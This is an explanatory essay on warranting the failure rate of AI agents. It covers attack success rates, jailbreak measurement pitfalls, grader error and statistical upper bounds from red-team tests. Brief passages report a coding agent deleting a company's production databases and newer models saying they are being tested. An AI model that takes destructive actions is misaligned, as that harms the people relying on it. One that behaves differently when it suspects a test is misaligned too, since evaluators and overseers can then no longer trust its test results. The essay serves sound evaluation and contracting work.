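# Warranting the failure rate of an AI system: quantitative security promises and liability

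## What a failure-rate warranty is and why buyers ask for one

A failure-rate warranty is a seller's contractual promise that an AI system will fail, or be successfully attacked, no more often than a stated rate. It is a kind of quantitative warranty, a promise that some measured rate will stay within a stated limit. Web-hosting companies have long promised 99.9% uptime on similar terms. AI agents are a newer product. They are systems built on language models that can read records, send messages and move money on somebody's behalf, and strangers can try to prompt them to misbehave.

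A hypothetical vendor sells a customer-service agent and promises that at most 1 in 1,000 conversations will end in an unauthorised disclosure or action, such as giving one customer's address to another or paying a refund that the company does not owe. As evidence, the vendor reports that its testers wrote 50 attack scenarios and ran 100 variants of each against the agent, and that none of these 5,000 simulated attacks succeeded. The buyer expects one million conversations a year, so the agent could fail 1,000 times a year, or nearly three times a day, without the vendor breaking its promise.

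### Measurement, bound, forecast, promise

People discussing such an offer can easily confuse several different numbers. The measured rate is the test result, 0 successes in 5,000 attempts. It does not show that the failure rate is zero, because a system that fails once in 20,000 attempts would usually produce the same result.

An upper bound is the highest rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level. A 95% confidence level means that the method of calculation gives a bound that holds 95 times in 100, if its assumptions are true. If none of 5,000 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound is about 6 in 10,000, which is below the promised 10 in 10,000. But this calculation assumes that the attempts are independent draws from the conditions the promise covers, and 100 variants of one scenario may well succeed or fail together.

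People who certify AI systems also distinguish the measured rate from the bound. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) reports a headline "reliability level" that is a point estimate, or best guess, of how often the system's most frequent answer is right. Anyone who needs a lower bound at 95% confidence has to use the same count to calculate it separately.

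A forecast estimates what will happen in the buyer's next million conversations. It depends on facts that no test contains, such as how many customers will try to cheat and whether the underlying model will change.

A vendor needs no evidence to promise payment if its system fails too often. A vendor that expected 1 failure in 500 might still sign at 1 in 1,000 if missing the target cost it little, and a cautious vendor with excellent tests might refuse to sign anything. The promised number is therefore informative only to the extent that missing it would harm the vendor.

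### Accidents and attacks

Some AI failures happen without anyone trying to cause them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers might cover AI agents, gives the example of Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy that the airline had to honour. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the production databases of a company called PocketOS in April 2026. If customers keep asking the same mix of questions and the system stays the same, last month's rate of such accidents is a fair guide to next month's.

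Attacks differ from ordinary failures because an attacker chooses the input. Trout and colleagues cite an autonomous agent that exploited a flaw in Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform, and gained read and write access to its database within two hours. A failure rate per thousand uses makes little sense here, because the flaw was always present and how often it was exploited depended on who was looking for it.

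The distinction matters for the invented vendor, because its test and its promise concern different quantities. The test measured an attack success rate: the share of attacks, from a stated set and with a stated number of attempts, that achieve the attacker's goal. The promise concerns the failure rate, the share of all conversations that end in a defined failure. Roughly,

failure rate = accidental failure rate + (share of conversations that are attacks × attack success rate).

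Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is an attack and 1 attack in 10 works. A million conversations then produce 10 failures from attacks, far below the limit the vendor promised. Now suppose somebody posts a trick on a forum, 1 conversation in 100 uses it, and it works half the time. The same agent then fails 5,000 times in a million conversations, five times the promised limit.

This gets worse if the attacker is adaptive, meaning they change method in response to the defence, or has a large attempt budget, meaning many tries. If a system blocks all 5,000 scripted attacks in a test, that is some evidence of how it will do against people who behave like the script, but much weaker evidence of how it will do against someone who reads the refusals and tries again.

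### Who wants the number, and for what

The vendor wants to promise a failure rate low enough to win the contract but high enough that it will rarely have to pay for exceeding it. It also wants the warranty to specify which inputs, tools, users and model version it covers, because a buyer who makes a change, such as connecting the agent to a new payment system, may change how often it fails.

A vendor usually builds its agent on a language model that another company trained. That model developer has good reason not to be a party to the vendor's warranty, since it cannot see what each vendor builds. Yet its decisions can change the failure rates of all the vendors using its model at once. Trout and colleagues report that three developers account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model would affect thousands of businesses at the same time.

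The insurer is also concerned about that shared defect. It wants a figure to set a premium, and it cares about the worst year at least as much as the average one. Past claims are a poor guide when the technology changes every few months, so Trout and colleagues propose that insurers substitute test results for some of the missing claims history.

If a vendor states a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a regulator will likely first ask whether the statement was true and whether the vendor had substantiation, the evidence a seller must have before making a factual claim about a product. The regulator may not care whether the rate is a good one.

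The buyer wants help with a decision it has to defend internally, and money if the decision goes wrong. Some survey evidence suggests the worry is real. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their adoption of AI over concerns about errors and malfunctions, and another in which over 90% wanted insurance designed for generative AI and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. These figures should be treated with caution, because Trout, the study's lead author, works for a company that underwrites AI, and people who say they would pay more may not do so. Still, the figures suggest that buyers lack assurance.

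The customer whose address the agent gave away did not sign the contract, and a promise about the failure rate does not help them. If the agent failed 400 times that year, it stayed within the warranted rate, so the vendor owes the buyer nothing under the warranty, even though 400 people may have been harmed. Liability law, not the warranty, determines whether those people can recover anything.

### Warranties and their neighbours

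Several legal and commercial instruments can carry the same number, and they do quite different work:

- A warranty is a seller's assurance about the thing it sells; if the assurance is false, the buyer can claim damages. In American law a factual statement that becomes part of the sale can be an express warranty even if nobody uses the word, so "at most 1 in 1,000" on a sales page may bind the vendor.
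- An indemnity is a promise to cover a specified loss, for instance the cost of a lawsuit by the customer whose address leaked. It need not depend on a rate at all.
- A service-level agreement sets performance targets for a running service, typically with a credit on the bill when the provider misses one.
- A certificate is an outside body's statement that it examined a system against some standard on some date. The certifier does not ordinarily compensate anyone if the system fails later.
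- An insurance policy moves a loss to a company that took a premium for bearing it. The policy for small American businesses that Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, describes covers, among other things, an AI tool that exceeds its authorised scope, exposes data or falls to adversarial manipulation.

Security companies offer breach warranties, which promise to pay a customer who suffers an incident that the product should have stopped. Insurers back some of these warranties. Armilla, which sells insurance-backed warranties for AI, explains in *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* that a contract or service-level agreement "states the promise" and the warranty "funds the remedy". One of its examples is a bank's AI assistant, for which the warranty supported claims that the assistant resisted jailbreaking (coaxing a model past its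 restrictions) and the disclosure of sensitive data. This is sales material, and it gives no failure rate.

Numerical guarantees for customer-service agents already exist, but they cover usefulness rather than security. Under the terms in Intercom's *What is the Fin Guarantee?*, the software company will pay $1 million to a customer in its success programme whose Fin agent resolves fewer than 65% of conversations. The customer must have more than 250,000 conversations a month, be in North America or Europe, and run Fin with particular software. A resolution rate is easier to guarantee than a rate of unauthorised disclosures, because resolutions happen constantly and both sides can count them. Disclosures are meant to be rare, and the buyer may never learn of one.

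### Why a promise to pay can be worth more than a claim

The standard economic argument starts with Akerlof (1970), *The Market for "Lemons"*, which asks what happens when sellers of used cars know their quality and buyers do not. In his example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at 1.5 times its quality, so every car should change hands. Suppose the price is 1. Only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5, which a buyer values at 0.75, and nobody will pay 1. If the price falls, owners of the better remaining cars also withdraw them. At any price p, the average quality is p/2, which is worth only 0.75p to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

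A vendor that spends heavily on security that buyers cannot see will probably struggle to charge for it. This is a weaker claim than the extreme result, which does not describe AI agents because they are selling briskly. Security is an especially bad case because security products appear to work until somebody attacks (Woods and Moore, *Cyber warranties*), and buyers cannot observe their effectiveness before purchase (Woods, 2023, *Lemons and Liability*). A difficulty peculiar to AI agents is that a buyer can test one today and learn nothing about how it will behave tomorrow, because the provider can silently swap the model behind it (Mittal, 2026, *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*).

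Publishing an AI system's failure rate may not be enough to persuade people to rely on it. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which participants worked through three kinds of task and could delegate each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. With no information about the systems, people used AI too little when bad systems were scarce and too much when they were common. Showing each system's accuracy, while hiding the quality of its data, helped people avoid bad systems enough to offset a doubling in their number. Yet even participants who saw all the information delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with delegating every decision to them. Erlei and colleagues suggest risk aversion as one possible reason for this reluctance. If so, a promise of compensation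 might reduce it where information alone did not, though the experiment did not include such a promise.

Akerlof lists guarantees first among the institutions that counteract the effects of hidden quality, because they move the risk to the seller. Guarantees can also help buyers tell reliable sellers from unreliable ones. Suppose the contract in the running example requires the vendor to pay $100 for every failure beyond the permitted 1,000. A vendor whose true rate is 1 in 2,000 has about 500 failures a year and pays nothing. One whose true rate is 1 in 100 has 10,000 failures and owes $900,000. The less reliable vendor must raise its price or decline to offer the warranty, and either response gives the buyer evidence about its failure rate. Woods and Moore argue that certification separates sellers less well because its upfront cost falls on good and bad products alike. Woods found that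 buyers rated security products with warranties somewhat higher than those without, but ratings also reflect things like customer service.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed why a warranty can work even where nobody can verify quality directly. It is hard to check how well a car was built but easy to see that it has broken down. If worse cars break down more often, a guarantee against breakdown can stand in for a guarantee of quality. Grossman also showed that rational buyers will treat anything less than a full warranty as a sign that the seller has something to hide.

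That last step does not apply well to AI agents. Grossman assumed a breakdown that is easy to observe and whose probability depends only on the seller's quality. A leaked address may go unnoticed for months, and its probability also depends on the attackers and on what the buyer has connected to the agent. Honest and dishonest vendors therefore both have good reason to offer a narrow warranty, so the buyer cannot tell them apart by its narrowness alone and has to look at what the terms leave out.

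A promise that looks sound can still fail. The vendor may not control what determines the failure rate. The failures may leave no record that could settle a dispute. A liability cap, the contract term that limits how much a party must pay, may reduce the $900,000 to a month's fees. Which promises about an AI system's failure rate can a vendor keep, a buyer enforce, and either side prove were kept or broken?

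## Defining the failure, the attacker and the unit of use

The hypothetical vendor promises that "at most 1 in 1,000 conversations will end in an unauthorised disclosure or action", but it doesn't specify what an unauthorised disclosure is, who decides, where one conversation stops and the next begins, or what sort of attacker it had in mind. Two honest people could therefore read the same year of logs, calculate failure rates that differ by a factor of ten, and disagree about whether the vendor kept its promise.

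### The failure and the grader

Suppose a woman asks where her husband's parcel is and the agent tells her, or the agent tries to send someone's address to a stranger and a filter blocks the message. Either event could count as a failure or not. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 conversations, one common borderline case can decide whether the vendor is in breach. For example, if 2 conversations in 1,000 are about a relative's order, that outcome can depend entirely on whether telling a relative counts as a failure.

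Borrowing a legal definition does not help much. The reinsurer Munich Re points out in *Insuring Generative AI* that the American definition of personal information covers anything "linked or linkable" to an individual. Courts can adapt such a broad definition to new cases, but its breadth makes the probability of a breach hard to estimate. Munich Re therefore expects the insurer and customer to agree on a narrower definition. For the vendor, this could be a short list of data fields.

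A rate also doesn't measure severity. Emailing out one address counts as one failure, the same as emailing out the entire customer list. The parties can exclude trivial events with a threshold, but they should also take the largest events out of the rate, since no buyer would regard 1,000 leaked customer lists as within tolerance.

Somebody then has to apply the definition to a million conversations, and in practice most of that work will fall to another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out how such a grader distorts the result:

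recorded rate = (true rate × share of real failures the grader catches) + ((1 − true rate) × share of harmless cases it wrongly flags).

When failures are rare, false alarms outnumber the real failures a grader catches. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 conversations and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, it records about 11 failures per 1,000, more than nine in ten of which are false alarms.

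The grader in the vendor's own test may have made the opposite error and missed real failures. It flagged nothing in 5,000 attacks, so it evidently raises few false alarms. But if it misses half of the real failures, the upper bound doubles from about 6 in 10,000 to about 12 in 10,000, which is above the promised limit.

Changing the grader can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack whose measured success rate was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based grader. With a grader built on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

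### The unit of use

Suppose 500 attackers each open 20 conversations with the agent in one year, and 1 attack in 10 works. Then 10,000 of the million conversations are attacks, and 1,000 of those make the agent fail. In a typical conversation, the agent takes five actions, such as looking up an order.

| Unit | Number in the year | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 5,000,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Conversation | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
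| Attack | 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Attacker | 500 | about 88 in 100 succeed at least once |
| Day | 365 | nearly 3 a day |

Every row describes the same agent in the same year. A vendor's sales team would presumably choose the first row.

The attacker row also assumes that each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success. If instead 50 of the attackers know a trick that always works and the other 450 always fail, there are still 1,000 failures of the system, but only 1 attacker in 10 succeeds. Converting a rate per attack into a rate per attacker therefore requires information on how the successes are distributed among attackers.

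Leaving accidents aside, the failure rate is the share of conversations attacked times the attack success rate. In the table, that is 1% × 10%, or 1 in 1,000, and the vendor just keeps its promise. If attacks become ten times as common, the failure rate rises to 10% × 10%, or 1 in 100, and the vendor is badly in breach even though its agent is no worse than before. The vendor can work only on the success rate, because attackers control how often they attack.

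The vendor can reasonably reply that the volume of attacks doesn't matter if the attack success rate is itself below 1 in 1,000, because the failure rate would stay within the limit even if every conversation that year were an attack. Its test puts an upper bound of about 6 in 10,000 on the attack success rate, so the test appears to cover any volume of attacks.

Simulated attacks can support a promised failure rate only if real attacks resemble them and are counted in the same units. Suppose each simulated attack was a single message, but a real user can send ten in a conversation. A success rate of 6 in 10,000 per message then becomes roughly 6 in 1,000 per conversation, which is six times the promised limit of 1 in 1,000.

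### Comparing published attack success rates

A buyer who cannot test several agents might compare the attack success rates that their vendors publish. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that such comparisons often support no conclusion about which system is safer. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which goals the attackers pursue and how often, and the conditions they work under. Comparing rates based on different threat models is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

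A 2023 study of ways to jailbreak a Llama 2 model reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. But the study generated 392 responses to each harmful request with its own method, counting a success if the most promising one was harmful, and only one response with the rival. A request that has a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

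Chouldechova and colleagues then put plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each. With the model set to produce more random output, they succeeded on 83% of the requests. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88% for the best one against that model. The two figures are not strictly comparable either, because the graders differed, but much of the success seems to have come from repeated attempts.

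The goals can also differ. One of the 160 "harmful" requests in that earlier comparison asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence of danger. The buyer in the running example should therefore ask what the attacker was trying to achieve in each of the vendor's 50 scenarios. If the goal in 40 of them was to make the agent swear, the clean result is little evidence of how it handles refunds.

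### Right on average and right every time

An average can hide how often a system fails a user, even when the set of inputs is fixed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered each question six times.

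The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get a whole family right, which requires sixteen correct answers, four on each of the four variants. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole families.

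Some of this is arithmetic, since sixteen answers give sixteen chances for an error. But Astra scored 92.4% on whole families, whereas its 97.8% on single tries would have given about 70% if its errors had fallen at random. Most of its errors are on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right only on some runs.

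A tester needs different methods to find these two kinds of error. Repeating an attack word for word will reveal an agent that sometimes fails, while rewording it may reveal a weakness that the original wording did not expose. Among the twelve best models, most of the families with any error had errors on only one of the four variants. This supports the vendor's use of 100 variants per scenario, though easy questions about pictures are quite different from attacks on a refund system.

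Kelly and colleagues counted a refusal as a failure because the questions in their study were harmless. A security warranty has to count a refusal as a success, since a refusal discloses nothing. But an agent that refused every request would never breach that warranty, so the buyer needs a separate number for usefulness, like the resolution rate that Intercom guarantees.

The accuracy of the grading also matters. A second model reviewed the answers that the grader had marked wrong and classified about 3% of them as possibly defensible. That is a good result for an automated grader, but it amounts to around 0.3% of all answers, three times the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 that the vendor is promising. When the promised rate is this low, a person has to check the answers that the grader flags.

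These percentages don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

### Operating conditions and the model version

Munich Re's conditions for insuring generative AI against false or harmful output in effect require these definitions to be settled first. The evaluation should concern a single specified task, and the developer should define the inputs clearly, for instance by restricting topics and format. The parties need a very clear definition of the error, and the tests should cover the whole range of inputs or a representative sample of it.

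The single-task condition seems well founded. Gemini 4 Carbon got 97.5% of whole families right in Kelly and colleagues' mathematical and symbolic category, but 69.9% in vision. If the buyer starts letting customers upload photographs of damaged goods, the old failure rate may no longer apply.

Bounding the inputs is harder for an agent with a text box. The vendor can declare that the agent handles orders and refunds, but an attacker can still type anything. A "representative sample" of inputs makes sense for honest customers, whose past questions are on file, but much less for attackers, who look for whatever the sample left out. For privacy breaches, Munich Re suggests simulating a large number of attacks and using the success rate to estimate how often losses will occur. But that frequency also depends on how many attacks will come, which the insurer would still have to guess.

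Certificates do not necessarily specify the conditions. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser notes that the AIUC-1 rules do not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses what to submit for certification. He advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

A model's name is not enough to identify the version. Kelly and colleagues had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their main results because requests for it had started going to Gemini 3.6 Flash before they ran their evaluation. Settings also affect performance. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on whole families fell from 92.4% to 74.3% when they lowered its reasoning effort from the highest setting they tested to low. A vendor could lower the reasoning effort to save money without changing the model. Munich Re reserves the right to pause or adjust a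 guarantee if the underlying model gets significantly worse.

### Promises stated as attacker effort

Makers of safes face the same difficulty, since they cannot know how many burglars will try to break in. A safe's rating instead gives the amount of effort by a described attacker that the safe will withstand.

The American testing company UL (2009) classifies safes by the tools used against them, the minutes of attack and the sides attacked. American Security's *What Level of Protection Is Right for You?* explains that a TL-30 safe's door must withstand 30 minutes of net working time against tools such as hand tools, drills and power saws. Entry means opening the door or making a hole of six square inches. The rating specifies what counts as failure and the attacker's equipment and working time, all of which the vendor's promise leaves vague.

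BRE Global's *LPS 1175* (2020), a British standard for doors, fences and similar barriers, defines the attacker as part of each rating. A door rated D10 resists one person with tool kit D for ten minutes. Ratings for kit F and above are based on two attackers. Only time spent using a tool counts. The standard does not cover explosives or vehicle impact.

One product can need a different number for each type of attack. The DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers* rates a Class 5 cabinet for US government use at 10 minutes against forced entry, 30 minutes against covert entry and 20 hours against surreptitious entry, the stealthiest kind. *Physical security controls for non-practitioners*, a US regulation on drug storage in the Code of Federal Regulations, measures attack time in man-minutes, so two burglars use up the time twice as fast as one.

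The European standard, which Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces, also weights the minutes by the tool used. Each tool has a coefficient per minute, which is higher if the tool makes noise or smoke that might give the burglar away, and a fixed value for how hard it is to obtain and use. Six minutes with a tool of coefficient 10 and fixed value 20 would score 80 units, the minimum a grade III safe must withstand before a tester gets partial access.

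The testers also study the manufacturer's drawings and choose the attack they expect to produce the lowest score. According to the standard, real burglaries are likely to take considerably longer than the tests. There is no similar presumption that real attackers will do worse than the vendor's 5,000 scripted attacks.

An equivalent promise for the agent might be that an attacker who has an ordinary customer account, knows how the agent works and changes method after each refusal will not obtain another customer's address within 200 attempts. A surge of attackers could not by itself make that promise false, and a tester could check it directly.

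However, it would be worth less than a safe rating in one respect: a burglar who has opened one safe needs just as long to open the next, while anyone can copy a successful prompt from a forum in seconds. The buyer would also still have to guess the number of attackers to estimate the expected loss. Delaying an attacker helps only if somebody responds in time, so a promise of 200 attempts is most useful to a buyer who locks accounts well before the 200th.

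### A definition clause for the running example

The clause below keeps the vendor's rate per conversation and borrows the described attacker from safe ratings. The particular figures are illustrative.

1. A failure is a conversation in which the agent gives the user another customer's postal address, telephone number, payment details or order history, or makes a refund or account change that the buyer's written policy does not allow. A refusal is not a failure, and neither is an attempt that another control stops before it takes effect.
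2. A failure that exposes more than ten customers or costs the buyer more than $1,000 is a major failure. The permitted rate does not excuse major failures, which the contract treats separately.
3. A conversation starts with a user's first message and ends after 30 minutes of silence or 40 user messages, whichever comes first. Every conversation counts, whether or not it is an attack.
4. The promise covers text conversations in English with logged-in customers on the buyer's website, whatever those customers type. The agent can read the order database and pay refunds of up to $200, and the buyer connects no other tools.
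5. The promise covers attackers who have an ordinary customer's access, know how the agent works and change method in response to refusals. The buyer limits each account to 20 conversations a day. Attacks that use staff access or stolen passwords do not count.
6. The promise covers the model version, reasoning setting, instructions and tool list in the attached schedule. The vendor will tell the buyer before any of these changes, or as soon as it learns of a change by the model's developer, and will repeat its tests on the new version. Until it has done so, the promise does not extend to that version.
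7. A reviewer whom both parties appoint will read every conversation that the automated grader flags, along with a random sample of the rest, and will decide which are failures.
8. In each contract year, the number of failures divided by the number of conversations will not exceed 1 in 1,000.

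## Calculating an upper bound from test results

None of the vendor's 5,000 simulated attacks succeeded. A buyer can use a one-line formula to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from that result, provided that several assumptions hold. Checking those assumptions takes much more work than applying the formula, and for this vendor one of them changes the bound.

### When every test is clean

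Suppose each simulated attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One test is then clean with probability 1 − p, and n tests are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Writing α for that 5%,

(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n).

With n = 5,000, the upper bound is 0.06%, or 6 in 10,000. When p is small, the formula is very close to −ln(α)/n, and since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the 95% bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces its formal version to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

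The more familiar "average plus or minus two standard errors" does not work here. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual standard error for a pass/fail score s on n questions as the square root of s(1 − s)/n. If no test fails, the standard error is zero, so the upper limit on the failure rate would be zero whether there were five tests or 5,000. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. When failures are rare, even a few thousand questions are not enough, because the method needs a reasonable number of failures.

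### When some tests fail

Clopper and Pearson published the exact method in 1934. If k of n tests fail, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = α,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. The left side is the chance of seeing k failures or fewer. With k = 0 it reduces to the formula above. In a spreadsheet, the answer is the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which applies the method to language models that grade other models' answers, includes a short proof that the true rate exceeds this bound at most a share α of the time.

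If one of the vendor's 5,000 attacks had succeeded, the bound would have been 9.5 in 10,000, just within the promised 10 in 10,000. If two had succeeded, it would have been about 12.6 in 10,000, which exceeds the promised rate.

| Rate to support at 95% confidence | Tests needed, no failures | Tests needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |
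| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 474,385 |

Promising a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many tests, and a single failure during testing raises the number required by nearly 60%. Published security tests are often far smaller. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested ways of protecting AI agents that run computer networks, and one safeguard allowed no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios. For this result, the formula above gives an upper bound of 1.24%, or about 1 in 80. *NetInjectBench* reports 1.58% because it uses a different formula and the upper end of a two-sided interval.

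### Fifty scenarios with a hundred variants each

The vendor's 5,000 attacks are 100 variants of each of 50 scenarios. If the agent refuses to give an address to a man who says he is the customer's husband, it will probably also refuse a man who says he is her brother. The second refusal is weaker evidence than a refusal in a new scenario would be.

Survey statisticians account for correlated results with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per scenario and ρ is the correlation between the results of two variants of the same scenario. The correlation is 0 if variants succeed or fail independently, and 1 if all variants of a scenario give the same result. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent tests that would be about as informative.

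If ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, the effective sample is about 240, and the upper bound is about 1.2%, twelve times the promised limit. The most cautious approach is to count each scenario once, which leaves 50 tests and a bound of 5.8%.

The figure of 0.2 is an assumption. The vendor can't estimate ρ from its own test, because every scenario gave the same result and the estimate requires variation. It would have to use an estimate from other data, and published estimates vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured 0.74 for variants of school maths problems made from one template, but only about 0.037 for coding tasks from the same software repository. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found 0.258 for answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones.

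| Correlation within a scenario | Source | Effective tests | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full independence | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 0.037 | Coding tasks (Qiu) | 1,070 | 0.28% |
| 0.2 | Assumption | 240 | 1.2% |
| 0.258 | Repeated answers (*Who Gets Named*) | 188 | 1.6% |
| 0.74 | Maths variants (Qiu) | 67 | 4.4% |
| 1 | Each scenario counts once | 50 | 5.8% |

The test would support 1 in 1,000 only if the correlation were below about 0.007. The maths templates seem the closest match to the vendor's variants because both keep a structure and change the details, but solving maths problems is not much like resisting fraud.

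The adjustment is also a rule of thumb, because the design effect describes how much an average varies, but the adjustment puts the effective sample size into a formula for zero failures. An alternative model gives each scenario its own success rate and assumes that these rates follow a beta distribution with the same correlation of 0.2. The resulting bound is about 0.44%, which is much lower than 1.2% but still more than four times the promised limit.

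Ignoring the grouping can make intervals much too narrow. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from only 10 templates, 95% intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time. Miller found that allowing for groups tripled the standard error on one reading test.

Adding more variants would barely help the vendor. With a correlation of 0.2, fifty scenarios are equivalent to at most 50/0.2 = 250 independent tests, however many variants each has. If the vendor instead spread the same 5,000 attacks over 2,500 scenarios with two variants each, the effective sample would be nearly 4,200, and a clean result would give a bound of 0.07%. That would support the promise, but someone would have to devise 2,500 different scenarios.

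The vendor had argued that the volume of attacks didn't matter because its attack success rate was below 1 in 1,000. That argument fails because the upper bound on that rate is 1.2%. The vendor could still keep its promise if attacks made up less than about 8% of conversations and accidental failures were negligible, but its test provides no evidence of either.

### The other assumptions

Besides independence, the bound assumes that the tests represent real use, that the grading is correct, that nobody used the results to decide when to stop testing or which tests to count, that the tested system is the one in use, and that it behaves the same way in testing and in use.

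A representative test draws its cases in the proportions in which they occur in use, which software engineers call the operational profile. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests drawn from this profile, which can estimate a failure rate, from tests that look for faults where engineers expect them. The vendor's scenarios are of the second kind. They could still support an estimate if the vendor weighted them by how often each type of attack occurs, but the weights can greatly affect the result. Suppose 10 of the 50 scenarios concern refunds, while 90% of real attackers want refunds. Most of the relevant evidence then comes from only 1,000 of the 5,000 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate for refund attacks is 3 in 1,000 even if the variants are independent. Attackers who adapt create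 a further problem because they change the profile in response to the defence.

If the automated grader misses a known share of successful attacks, dividing the bound by the share it catches corrects for the error. For a grader that misses a fifth of them, dividing by 0.8 raises the bound from 0.06% to 0.075%, which is still within the promise, although the same correction raises the clustered bound from 1.2% to about 1.5%.

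The grader's miss rate is also an estimate. If the vendor gives the grader 100 known failures and it flags 80, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 72%, which makes the unclustered bound 0.083%. Either estimate could be wrong, so combining two calculations at 95% confidence guarantees only 90% confidence in the result.

Asking the same grader repeatedly does little to reduce its errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Using different models helps only somewhat. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families made such similar errors that they were equivalent to about two independent judges.

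A vendor can also invalidate the bound by choosing when to stop testing. An agent that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 tests in a row. If the vendor starts again after every failure and reports only a clean run, it has a better than even chance of getting one within 14 attempts. A vendor that repairs the agent after each successful attack and then reruns the same 5,000 attacks will eventually get a clean result, but that shows only that the repairs work on those attacks. To calculate a valid bound, the vendor needs to test the repaired agent on new attacks.

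Selecting the best of several versions has a similar effect. Suppose the vendor tries 20 sets of instructions for its agent, tests each on 5,000 attacks and sells the one with no successes. The standard correction divides α by the number of versions, so α falls from 5% to 0.25% and the bound doubles to 12 in 10,000, which exceeds the promised rate even with full independence. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies this correction when choosing among prompts for a model that screens out attacks. A buyer should therefore ask how many versions the vendor tested, as well as how the chosen version performed.

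The tested system must also be the one that customers use. If the model, tools or settings change, the old tests count only to the extent that the buyer has reason to think the new system is no worse.

Finally, the agent must behave the same way in tests and in use. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that newer Claude models more often said they were being tested.

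Small doubts about each assumption add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, analysed part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To be 95% confident in a conclusion that rested on seven components, they needed 99.3% confidence in each one. The 95% confidence in the vendor's bound does not account for doubt about the six assumptions here. If a buyer is 95% sure of each assumption and the doubts are independent, the buyer should be only about 74% sure that all six hold.

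### What 95% confidence means

The 95% confidence level describes the method of calculation. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a test would produce this few failures at most 5% of the time. Many people read this as a 95% probability that the vendor's rate is below the bound, which is a different claim and can be badly wrong.

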